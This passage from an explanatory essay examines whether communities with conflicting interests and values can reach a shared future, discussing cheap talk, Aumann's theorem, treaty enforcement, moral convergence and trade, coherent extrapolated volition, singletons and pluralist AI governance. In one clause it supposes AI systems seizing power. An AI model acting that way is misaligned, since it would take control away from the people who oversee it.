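| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

With only one word, the coastal community either says the same thing whatever it knows or talks at random. Game theorists call this *babbling*. The inland community ignores it and pays 0.5 every time. With a bias of only 0.02, the coastal community can describe small dangers fairly precisely, but it still has only one word for all dangers above 0.64, because the inland community has most reason to doubt alarming reports.

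The coast speaks vaguely and the inland community discounts what it hears because their interests conflict, and both lose by it. An outsider would probably see a communication problem, but a better translator would change nothing, because both already understand every word. Failed communication can thus be an effect of conflicting interests, which is the reverse of the order that Gubrud proposed. Both accounts predict that communities will misjudge or distrust each other, so evidence that they do does not settle which account is right.

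Gubrud's view could still be right under this model. Babbling is always possible, even between communities that want exactly the same thing. If the inland community expects nonsense, it will not listen, so the coastal community has no reason to choose its words with care. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, when interests coincide there is also an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. A history of distrust could leave two such communities in the babbling equilibrium instead, and better communication would then solve the problem.

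Even when interests differ, the inland community may have sources other than the coast. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) shows that several informed speakers can together reveal the truth about a question with more than one dimension, however biased each of them is. Roughly, the listener relies on each speaker only for the part of the question on which that speaker has no reason to mislead. The inland community could also put its own gauges in the sea, or fine the coast for false reports, so that the coast's reports would no longer be cheap talk.

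### Whether honest people can agree to disagree

A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann seems much more encouraging for anyone who hopes that talk can unite people. A person's *prior* for an event is the probability they give it before seeing any evidence, and their *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal.

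He illustrated this with a coin that may be weighted in any way. Two people start out thinking every weighting equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, they may need more than one exchange, but they will keep revising their numbers until they agree.

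The short proof starts with the set of all situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. If the first person's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in each of these situations, so it must also equal the probability that person assigns to the event across the whole set. The same holds for the second person. Because they have the same priors, they assign the same probability to the event across the whole set, so their posteriors must be equal.

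Common knowledge is a strict condition. In another of Aumann's examples, one person's posterior is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior, but they still disagree because the second person is not sure that the first knows hers.

Econlib (2015) quotes Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Gubrud, on why the result is so strong. Another person's opinion summarizes everything that person knows, so hearing it can be enough to remove differences that come from having different information. If people who talk freely still disagree about how dangerous a technology is, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. This gives Gubrud some support, because failed communication is one way an assumption could be false.

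Aumann noted that people's posteriors also become common knowledge if they tell each other what those posteriors are and trust each other. The coast and the inland community cannot have that trust as long as one gains by misleading the other. The assumption of equal priors comes from John Harsanyi, who held that rational people given exactly the same information have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this assumption, since people who respect each other do disagree strongly. He did not think the evidence conclusive, because each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may also disregard information they find unpleasant, which is close to Hanson's reason for expecting good arguments to fail.

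Aumann's theorem is also about facts. The two towns could agree on the probability of every possible result of building the dam and still want different things from the river.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Communities that agree on the facts and the terms still have to keep their word. There is no world government to make states do so, and a state can usually withdraw from a treaty. Starting in 1994, the economist Scott Barrett studied which treaties could survive under these conditions. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

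Suppose that 100 identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and that each country's cut is worth 3 to every country, including itself. If all of them cut, each has a net gain of 290. But a country that acts alone pays 10 for a benefit of 3, so none of them cuts.

Four countries gain from signing a treaty, since each pays 10 and gets 12. If one left, the other three would each be paying 10 for a benefit of 9 and would stop cutting, so the one that left would lose its net gain of 2. All four therefore stay. With five members, one could leave and get 12 for nothing instead of a net gain of 5, because the other four would carry on. Membership stops at four, and almost all of the possible gain is lost.

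Now suppose that each cut is worth only 0.101 to each country. Ninety-nine members would get slightly less than their cuts cost them, so the treaty needs all 100 and each has a reason to stay, but each gains only 0.1. Barrett also found in more realistic models that a self-enforcing treaty can have many members when there is little to gain from cooperation, and few when there is a lot.

Negotiators can also attract members by asking less of them. Countries deter each other from leaving a treaty by threatening to cut less if one does, but this works only if they would follow through. In a large group, the others lose little when one country leaves and would lose a great deal by stopping their own cuts, so they would rather keep cutting. A country that has promised only a small cut gains little by leaving, so it can be deterred by a mild response, which the others might actually carry out.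 Treaties with many members therefore tend to have small commitments.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued similarly that states cooperate only as deeply as they expect to be able to enforce. If so, the fact that states mostly keep their treaties may show only that they promised little. Fearon replied that if weak enforcement were limiting what leaders could agree to, they should be visibly unhappy about it and looking for better ways to enforce agreements. He found some sign of this in the nuclear arms talks of the 1950s, but thought disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle. He also warned that states that expect a deal to be unenforceable may never begin serious talks, so researchers who study actual negotiations will tend to find disputes over terms and miss the deals that nobody tried to make.

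Changing the game can change these results. Suppose that members of the pollution treaty refuse to trade with outsiders, and that trade with any one country is worth 0.2. Joining costs a country a net 7, because it pays 10 and gets back 3 from its own cut. It also gains trade with members but loses trade with the remaining outsiders. When ten countries belong, the ban makes joining even less attractive. When eighty belong, a newcomer gains 16 in trade and loses less than 4, so it joins. Joining becomes worthwhile once just over two thirds of countries belong, and by then members lose little trade through the ban because few outsiders are left. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-members in this way.

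The first countries to join would still take a risk. Negotiators can remove it by writing in a threshold, so that the treaty takes effect only when, say, seventy have ratified it. There may also be a natural threshold. If a disaster costing each country 50 will follow unless all 100 make their cuts, each has good reason to pay 10 for its own cut as long as it expects the others to pay too. The countries then mainly need to reassure one another, which they can do by talking. But if scientists know only that the threshold lies somewhere within a wide range, any one country's cut is unlikely to be decisive, and each is again tempted to leave the cost to others.

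Side payments help most when countries differ. A country that would gain little from the cuts may join if those that would gain a lot cover its costs. They could offer money or concessions on another issue, and communities with different moral aims might compensate one another by helping each other's causes. But each country that benefits would still prefer the others to provide the compensation.

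## Whether reflection or trade could bring people to a good common future

Theories of voting and bargaining take people's preferences as given. Some philosophers have asked whether those preferences would converge if people had better information and enough time to think. If so, A, B and C might one day agree and no longer need to vote. If not, the communities could still trade, with each giving way on the matters it cares about less.

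Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill examine both hopes in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the long-term future. They start from a claim they had defended earlier, that only a narrow range of futures, which they call "mostly great", would achieve most of the value open to humanity. A world without poverty or disease could still fall far short of this, for example if people created digital minds and treated them badly. The narrower the range, the more closely people have to agree to reach it, so a reader who thinks many different futures would be about equally good has less reason to worry about the essay's conclusions.

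According to the essay, *widespread, accurate, motivational convergence* would be enough for a good common future. This means that most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes a future good, and that this understanding would strongly motivate them to pursue it. They must want to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be unexpected. Someone who helps the poor, and would carry on unchanged after learning that another cause was better, lacks this motive. If such convergence were certain, it would hardly matter who ruled the world, since even a dictator would discover the good and pursue it. A surprising number of readers of the essay's early drafts believed this.

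Moorhouse and MacAskill ask only whether people would converge under reasonably good conditions. They set aside extinction, a future that nobody chooses, false beliefs that spread too easily to correct, and lock-in. Any of these could prevent a good outcome even if people would otherwise have agreed.

### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Many of their moral disputes are really disputes about facts. For example, two people may disagree about whether euthanasia should be legal only because they expect different consequences. Gubrud's diagnosis fits such cases well, because better information and more careful discussion could settle them.

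Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without sharing any deeper aim. Suppose one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure, and another thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Both want to cure painful diseases, but they would disagree about later improvements. If technology could reshape minds, the first might aim for a state of bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second would consider a poor life.

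Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that some present agreement comes from pressure to conform rather than from shared values. Their example is the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after heavy pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, however, so agreement that begins under pressure can become sincere.

Their other reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. This holds only if nothing pulls people towards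 the same place. If good arguments exerted even a weak pull, the distance would eventually stop growing. So the model shows that people who agree now could diverge later, but it gives little reason to think they will.

The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy might suggest that people's values tend to converge on good ones. Surveys can test whether values are converging today, but past convergence might not continue in any case. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. These values may also have helped industrial economies to grow, an advantage that could disappear once machines do most of the work. And many groups won better treatment by organising and protesting, which chickens cannot do and digital minds could not do if their makers had designed them never to complain.

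AI systems might one day reason about ethics better than any human. They could correct factual mistakes and point out errors in people's reasoning, but people might not want advice that challenged their aims. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice. A man might suspect that after countless years of reflection he would no longer favour his partner over a stranger, but still buy her a birthday present. Hanson similarly replied to Gubrud that people hold many of their beliefs for reasons other than accuracy.

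Wealth might make people more generous, since the desire for personal comforts fades as people satisfy it, while the desire to help others may fade more slowly. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about 16 trillion dollars, which would bring in 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about 50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This share may understate their generosity, because they reinvest most of their income. Giving may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend, according to a footnote to the essay. But some selfish desires, such as the desire to own ever more galaxies, may never fade.

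### If morality is objective, and if it is not

The main argument against convergence covers two theories of morality. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and *anti-realism* is the rejection of that view.

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts on which people's beliefs could converge. But if those facts don't depend on what people want, most people might find them strange or even repellent. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their interests, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, people may accept these truths without acting on them.

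This argument shows that convergence could fail even if realism is true, but not that it probably would. To avoid an unwelcome truth, people need some idea of what it is, and they may find it hard to stay ignorant if their neighbours discuss it openly. The truth may also be less alien than Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose. They accept that convergence is more likely if realism is true than if it is false.

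Among anti-realist views, they concentrate on *subjectivism*, which holds that what is best depends on a person's own preferences. On the simplest version, accurate convergence would require everyone to come to share a given person's present preferences, which is very unlikely. A more plausible version appeals to what a person would prefer after ideal reflection. But a single correct way to reflect would be an objective standard of the kind that subjectivists doubt. If people choose their own ways of reflecting, some will trust their intuitions and others will prefer simple principles. Even two people who both wanted to maximize pleasure in the world would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences were the most pleasant, and under subjectivism no fact would settle this.

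One reply is that everyone could converge on whatever experiences minds find most attractive, but people also value hard exercise and sad films. Some readers said that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare these readers to a six-year-old who is sure that he and a classmate will be best friends forever.

The subjectivist argument also depends on how few experiences each person would value almost as much as the best one. Two people do not need to agree on which experience is best if each would be nearly satisfied with the other's choice. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely because, in their view, most experiences would be less than half as valuable per unit of resources as the best ones, though nobody has measured this.

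Arguments like these can show that intelligence, goodwill and time do not guarantee agreement, but without data they cannot establish how likely agreement is. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the essay's arguments led him to raise this to nearly 10 per cent, and he later settled on 5 to 10 per cent. Since arguments alone raised his estimate at least fivefold, other people could reasonably arrive at very different figures.

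### Leaving the answer to humanity's future judgement

Communities that cannot agree on a goal might still agree on a way of finding one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed such a method for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. The system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B.

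The system would estimate what each person would want under these conditions and act where the results cohere. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. In Yudkowsky's view, this might justify protecting cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with them.

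When people's wishes do not cohere, the right response depends on why. If the answer depends on decisions that humanity has yet to make, the system should leave the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic for the system to work out, the project should fail visibly and safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, gives the example of people who agree that they do not want an AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings. The system should protect them and let them choose their own toppings.

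This works for pizza because one person's topping does not affect anyone else's. It would not help A, B and C, because companies would keep developing their technology in the meantime. The system would also have to weigh one person's strong wish against many people's weak ones, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how to do that.

Yudkowsky also worried that 80 per cent of humanity might still be selfish after extrapolation and vote to exclude the rest. He refused to add a bill of rights, because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. He suggested instead that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted result and approve or reject it. He never regarded the proposal as finished, and wrote in the essay that it had become obsolete in only two days. Arbital describes the method as far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI system.

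Even so, people may find it easier to agree on a method than on its results. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to settle the question by experiment. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection, so people may accept a shared process more readily now than once they know who would win.

The *long reflection* applies the same idea to human institutions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that could end its prospects, and then take as long as it needs to decide what kind of future it wants. Until it had decided, it would avoid irreversible steps. Communities would need to agree only on what not to do yet, which should be easier than agreeing on a final goal.

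Hanson objected in 2021 that ordinary life is full of irreversible change, because many small choices add up to changes that are impractical to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government much more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. Such a government might itself be the lock-in that reflection was supposed to avoid. Followers of a faith who believe they already know the right future would also have little reason to wait. If reflection resembles a random walk, people could disagree more at the end than they did at the start.

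### Trade between people with different values

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence, where a minority might come to the right moral view and then bargain with everyone else. That minority could perhaps be as small as one person in a million, after allowing for differences in power.

Such a bargain would be a *moral trade*, an exchange between parties with different values that each thinks will make the world better. Ord, in *Moral Trade* (2015), compared it to two children swapping packed lunches because each prefers the other's. In an example from the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *moral trade*, Greg wants Paul to be a vegetarian, and Paul wants Greg to give more to the poor. Paul gives up meat, and in return Greg gives 1 per cent of his income to a charity that fights poverty. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, points out that these gains depend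 on people having different beliefs, just as the gains from ordinary trade depend on their having different tastes. In his view, even Democrats and Republicans could make such deals.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a much larger trade. In their example, most people want a comfortable future that they would recognise as good, and the Milky Way has more than enough room for it. A smaller group thinks the best future has the greatest possible total wellbeing, wherever it is. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. This works because the majority would gain very little from more galaxies, while the minority values each additional galaxy as much as the last.

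Groups might also trade because they differ in which places they prefer, how soon they want things, or how much risk they will accept. Sometimes the same resources can serve two sets of values. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise.

Trade helps much less if both groups want different things without limit. For example, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either would probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect limitless desires to become more common as people grow richer and reflect more, so the easiest trades could become rarer.

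The engineer Eric Drexler is more hopeful. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that advanced technology could make the gains from cooperation so large that fighting over shares would make little sense. Suppose that two states have 1 unit of wealth each, and that a new technology will raise the total to 2,000. They can split it evenly, or one state can try to seize 90 per cent, which would leave it with 1,800 units if it succeeds and its original 1 if it fails. If that state values every tenfold increase in wealth equally, it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 8 per cent. If the technology only doubled the total to 4, the same state would accept a 45 per cent chance of failure.

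But if the state valued every extra unit equally, it would accept a 44 per cent chance of failure even with 2,000 units at stake. Drexler's argument, like the division of the galaxies, therefore works best for people who would be nearly satisfied with a large but limited share. It may also fail if a state cares about having more than its rival, since growth cannot put both of them ahead.

Every such deal also needs enforcement. Greg has to trust that Paul does not eat meat in private and was not about to give it up anyway. A promise about distant galaxies would have to last far longer, and if one side grew stronger in the meantime, it might break the promise, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent systems could write unbreakable contracts and find deals that people would miss. This remains speculative, and contracts do not help a group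 without bargaining power. A few people who held all the power might leave out the best moral views entirely. A majority could also ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly, as most rich countries do with psychedelic drugs.

### Threats

Paul could also start eating more meat than he likes so that Greg will pay him to stop, which would be closer to extortion than to trade. In a starker example from the essay, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She commits to mistreating a great many animals unless he gives her resources for something he considers worthless. Whether or not he agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

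Moorhouse and MacAskill use an example to show how a small amount of extortion could cancel all the gains from trade. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats, and the other 99 per cent to do as much good as possible. If good and bad outcomes count equally, the total value is 99 − 1 = 98 out of a possible 100. If bad outcomes weigh a hundred times as much, it is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Bad outcomes might weigh this heavily because suffering matters more than happiness, or because it takes far fewer resources to produce.

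Thomas Cederborg found a similar danger in one procedure for combining people's values. Suppose delegates for every moral view bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Imagine that 1 per cent of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is a hundred times as bad as the best future is good. If anyone else who won the lottery would create that best future, the other 99 per cent can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 without a deal. Since this is below zero, they would do better to give the 1 per cent all the resources in exchange for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the point in a 2023 note on Arbital and concluded that nobody should use such a lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

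Even threats that nobody carries out can transfer resources to those who are willing to make them, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the right moral view would be less willing than others. Laws against blackmail and duress stop some threats, but no legal system yet excludes all the kinds that worry them. Someone could announce that they will never give in, but an extortionist might suspect a bluff and carry out one threat to test them. In 2018, Tobias Baumann proposed another defence: giving an AI system that bargains for someone an extra, harmless goal. An extortionist might then threaten that goal instead, and carrying out the threat would do little real damage.

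Much of Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion depends on threats, which they admit they have not studied closely. Researchers publish little about threats for fear of encouraging them. If people could prevent threats, trade could lead to a mostly great future on most of the moral views that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider. The exceptions are views that value every extra unit of resources as much as the last. If people carried out even a modest number of threats, trade would probably be enough only if there is a limit to how good the future can be and a small amount of good can make up for a small amount of bad.

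### Goods that everyone values a little

People with limitless desires may still have something to trade if they share a weaker aim. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) defines a *moral public good* as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Everyone who values such a good benefits when it exists, even if they didn't pay for it.

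Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of himself, or with happy civilisations that everybody values a little. He values a galaxy of his own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, and he doesn't value other people's copies at all. Acting alone, everyone makes copies. But if everyone switches to happy civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies of them, which he values as much as a thousand galaxies of his own copies. By comparison, when two people trade over their separate aims, each can at best double what he has.

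This is the towns' collective action problem on a much larger scale, because each owner would prefer the others to switch while he went on making copies. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would fail if one person refused, and one that needs only 90 per cent to sign gives each person a reason to hold back and hope that enough others do. People who could edit their own minds might even make themselves stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people for shared goods, with power spread widely so that many people contribute.

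These results depend on people's preferences. If people give a fixed share of their wealth to moral causes no matter how much good their gifts do, coordination will not make them give more. Forethought thinks people behave roughly like this today. Researchers could test this by varying how much good each gift does and seeing whether people give more, though the results would show only how people behave now.

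People may also work together for goals narrower than the good of humanity. Suppose a nationalist values a benefit to his country a hundred times as much as an equal benefit to the world. He would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people on earth. A group could even agree to fund something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

### Aiming for the best future or improving the present one

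Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for a mostly great future to an expedition sailing to a small, distant island. A reader challenged this picture in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion with Moorhouse, preferring to think of society as a ship already sailing through better and worse waters, whose crew should improve the ship. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think that convergence is unlikely, trade faces serious obstacles and threats could destroy most of the value, so the expedition will probably miss the island. Steadily improving the ship would do some good wherever it ended up.

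Moorhouse agreed that the path matters as well as the outcome. He hoped that aiming for a great future and improving an ordinary one would usually call for similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. The reader replied that the nearest improvement may lead away from the best outcome, a point from Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. For example, A, B and C might make their technology safer by creating a powerful global regulator, and later find that nobody can replace it.

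Moorhouse also pointed out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future could achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible and still be far better than the present. So divided communities can cure diseases and reduce poverty without agreeing on what the best future would be, as long as nothing they do rules out a future that one of them would later want.

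## Whether humanity needs a common goal at all

Communities that cannot agree on the best future may not need to. Neighbours can follow different faiths and careers as long as they obey the same traffic laws. They share some rules, and an authority that enforces them, without sharing a goal. Much of the dispute over whether humanity should unite is about which of the three it would have to share: rules, an authority or a goal.

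### The case for some unity

The planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2019), in *Widening Perspectives*, argues that climate change, weapons of mass destruction and biodiversity loss need global action, and that narrow national and religious loyalties hinder it. He hopes that learning the shared history of the universe and life will widen people's outlook and help unite the world politically. He accepts that nobody can deduce values from a factual history, so he relies on that history to influence how people see themselves.

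The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a more abstract kind of unity, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, called a *singleton*. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a very powerful AI system could each be a singleton. So could a moral code whose followers favoured one another, if enough people followed it to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. People inside a singleton could still pursue their own goals, as citizens of a democracy do.

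Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve coordination problems that might defeat a world of independent powers. One is an arms race, for which he cited Gubrud's earlier work on nanotechnology. Another is a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the racers are competing for. His broadest worry was that whatever survives and multiplies best will spread, whether or not anyone values it. A singleton could change which traits and practices succeed. Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into states and alliances. This trend is weak evidence, since it could stop well short of a single group.

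### A future that nobody chooses

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, examines the worry about selection in more detail. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied does not count, and neither does competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future could be good or bad.

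His main historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, so most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice. In future, digital minds might compete for work until they lost every trait that did not help them do it. Bostrom has suggested they could even stop being conscious.

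Modern countries do keep some practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi replies that countries may not always be free to keep such practices. People today have far more wealth than they need to survive, and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out inefficient customs. If growth and invention slow down, competition could again force countries to give up these customs.

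Assadi considers three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but lead to a future people do not want. Without a world government, states might do the same through strong coordination. If they failed to coordinate, a strong advantage for defence over attack could let each community ignore its competitors, because none could conquer it.

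No world government has ever existed. Assadi thinks one could form if national elites gradually gave up power to global bodies, or if one country grew so much faster economically than the others that it could conquer them. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 to about 15 per cent after it became the first country to industrialise. But even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time the earth can support life.

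Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved to the next one each day and policed the scheme themselves. States might copy such arrangements by depositing money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or by jointly building machines to enforce it. However, a partner could hide a trick in the machine. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write harmless-looking software for checking that a state was dismantling real nuclear weapons. The winning program could be fooled by an object that contained very little nuclear material.

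The sea may once have protected some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans, because farmers could not yet cross it. The distances of space might one day protect communities in a similar way, but Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will favour defence over attack in the long run.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, its probability has a lower bound:

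P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

This is a lower bound because even a world government might fail to control competition. The formula also leaves out the possibility of humanity going extinct or AI systems seizing power, either of which would make an evolutionary future less likely.

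Assadi gives no probabilities of his own and concludes only that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake. The bound is 12.5 per cent if each factor is one half, but only 0.8 per cent if each condition is 80 per cent likely even when the others have failed. Moderate confidence in each condition therefore makes the bound very small. But states that had failed to form a world government might well be bad at coordinating in other ways too, which would make 80 per cent hard to defend.

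None of the three conditions requires people to share a goal, although Assadi expects coordination to be easier if they do.

### The case for staying divided

Some readers of Genesis have thought that the builders of Babel were better off scattered, because their single project was dangerous. The law professor Craig Lerner recounts several of these readings in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018). The first-century historian Josephus blamed the tower on King Nimrod, who had turned the government into a tyranny. In his account, God saw that the Flood had not made people wiser, and confused their languages instead of destroying the builders. St Jerome thought that God had scattered the builders for their own good.

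Immanuel Kant partly agreed. In a 1786 essay that Lerner quotes, he wrote that Scripture was right to treat the merging of peoples into one society, free from all outside danger, as an obstacle to culture. He argued that rulers who feared war needed wealth, and had to allow commerce and some liberty to get it. But he thought such a merger was an obstacle only at humanity's stage of development at the time, and that a lasting peace would be good for people once their culture was perfect. Modern weapons have weakened his argument, because a war that might have spurred reform in 1786 could now kill the people who would carry out the reforms.

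In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a federation of free states and warned against a single state that absorbed all the others. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He also held that differences of language and religion help to keep peoples from merging, so on this view the confusion of languages protects against despotism.

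John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a reason to value human differences. People make mistakes about how to live, so Mill wanted them to try different "experiments of living" and learn from the results. If all of humanity adopted one way of life, nobody could compare it with another. Mill limited this freedom to conduct that does not harm others, and learning from an experiment is harder if it could also kill the people who are not taking part.

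A global plan can also spread one group's error to everyone. Lerner mentions a proposal to cool the earth by scattering billions of refractors to dim the sun. If they dimmed it too much, people might be unable to retrieve them. He argues that separate states are easier to hold to account than global bodies and less likely to threaten humanity's future. But one state could launch the refractors alone, so division would not necessarily prevent this mistake.

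The gravest risk is a tyranny that never ends. Bostrom warned that a singleton would leave humanity with no fallback if it went wrong. Today a badly governed state may fall behind its rivals, lose people to emigration, or face a revolution by citizens who have seen something better abroad. A bad world state would face none of these pressures, because there would be no other states. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that such a state could stagnate safely. Its rulers could forbid all change, which is easier than working out which changes would threaten them. Bostrom thought surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent. He suggested that a good one could keep a variety of societies within it as a precaution, but its people would have to trust it to go on doing so.

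### Progress as a patchwork quilt

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues treat disagreement as the normal condition of society. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they present the views as their own. The quilt image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a huge, multicoloured quilt than like seeing a deep truth more clearly.

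Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, the idea that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would come to hold the same beliefs and values. Their main example of a plan that relies on it is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers who replaced Euclid's axiom found other consistent geometries, some of which describe curved surfaces, and Leibo and colleagues think people could likewise build a consistent approach to AI safety without assuming convergence.

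The case Leibo and colleagues make is partly empirical. Many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. People also depend on customs whose workings they do not understand, so a community cannot easily tell which of its rules are essential and which are arbitrary. Some communities trust repeated experiments as evidence while others trust sacred texts or the wisdom of elders, so Leibo and colleagues do not assume that people will come to agree even on questions of fact.

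This evidence cannot refute the axiom, because nobody has yet reasoned under ideal conditions, but it suggests that communities should not wait for agreement before building institutions. The claim about facts goes further than the argument needs. A disease is just as deadly where people doubt the statistics, and communities that disagree about how deadly it is will struggle to agree on precautions. Leibo and colleagues themselves accept that better information might settle some disputes, while others come from incompatible values.

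Leibo and colleagues argue that *social technologies*, such as conventions, courts, property rules and parliaments, hold a divided society together. People who don't share a court's values may still accept its ruling because they think the procedure was fair, because the system suits them, or out of habit. The state may also compel them to comply, as the US federal government did when it enforced desegregation. Leibo and colleagues borrow two terms from the blogger Scott Alexander: *mistake theory*, which attributes disagreement to errors that better reasoning could correct, and *conflict theory*, which attributes it to real differences of interest and value. They think mistake theory underlies much work on AI alignment, including coherent extrapolated volition, and they favour a version of conflict theory.

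They would apply the same approach to AI systems. Developers would adapt each system to its users and purpose instead of training every system on one set of values. A risky joke might suit an assistant for comedy writers but not one that gives technical support. Communities would help set the norms for the systems they use, and the systems would keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over the systems. The company that supplied the underlying model would still maintain basic safety limits, so communities would have to accept some common limits and decide who sets them.

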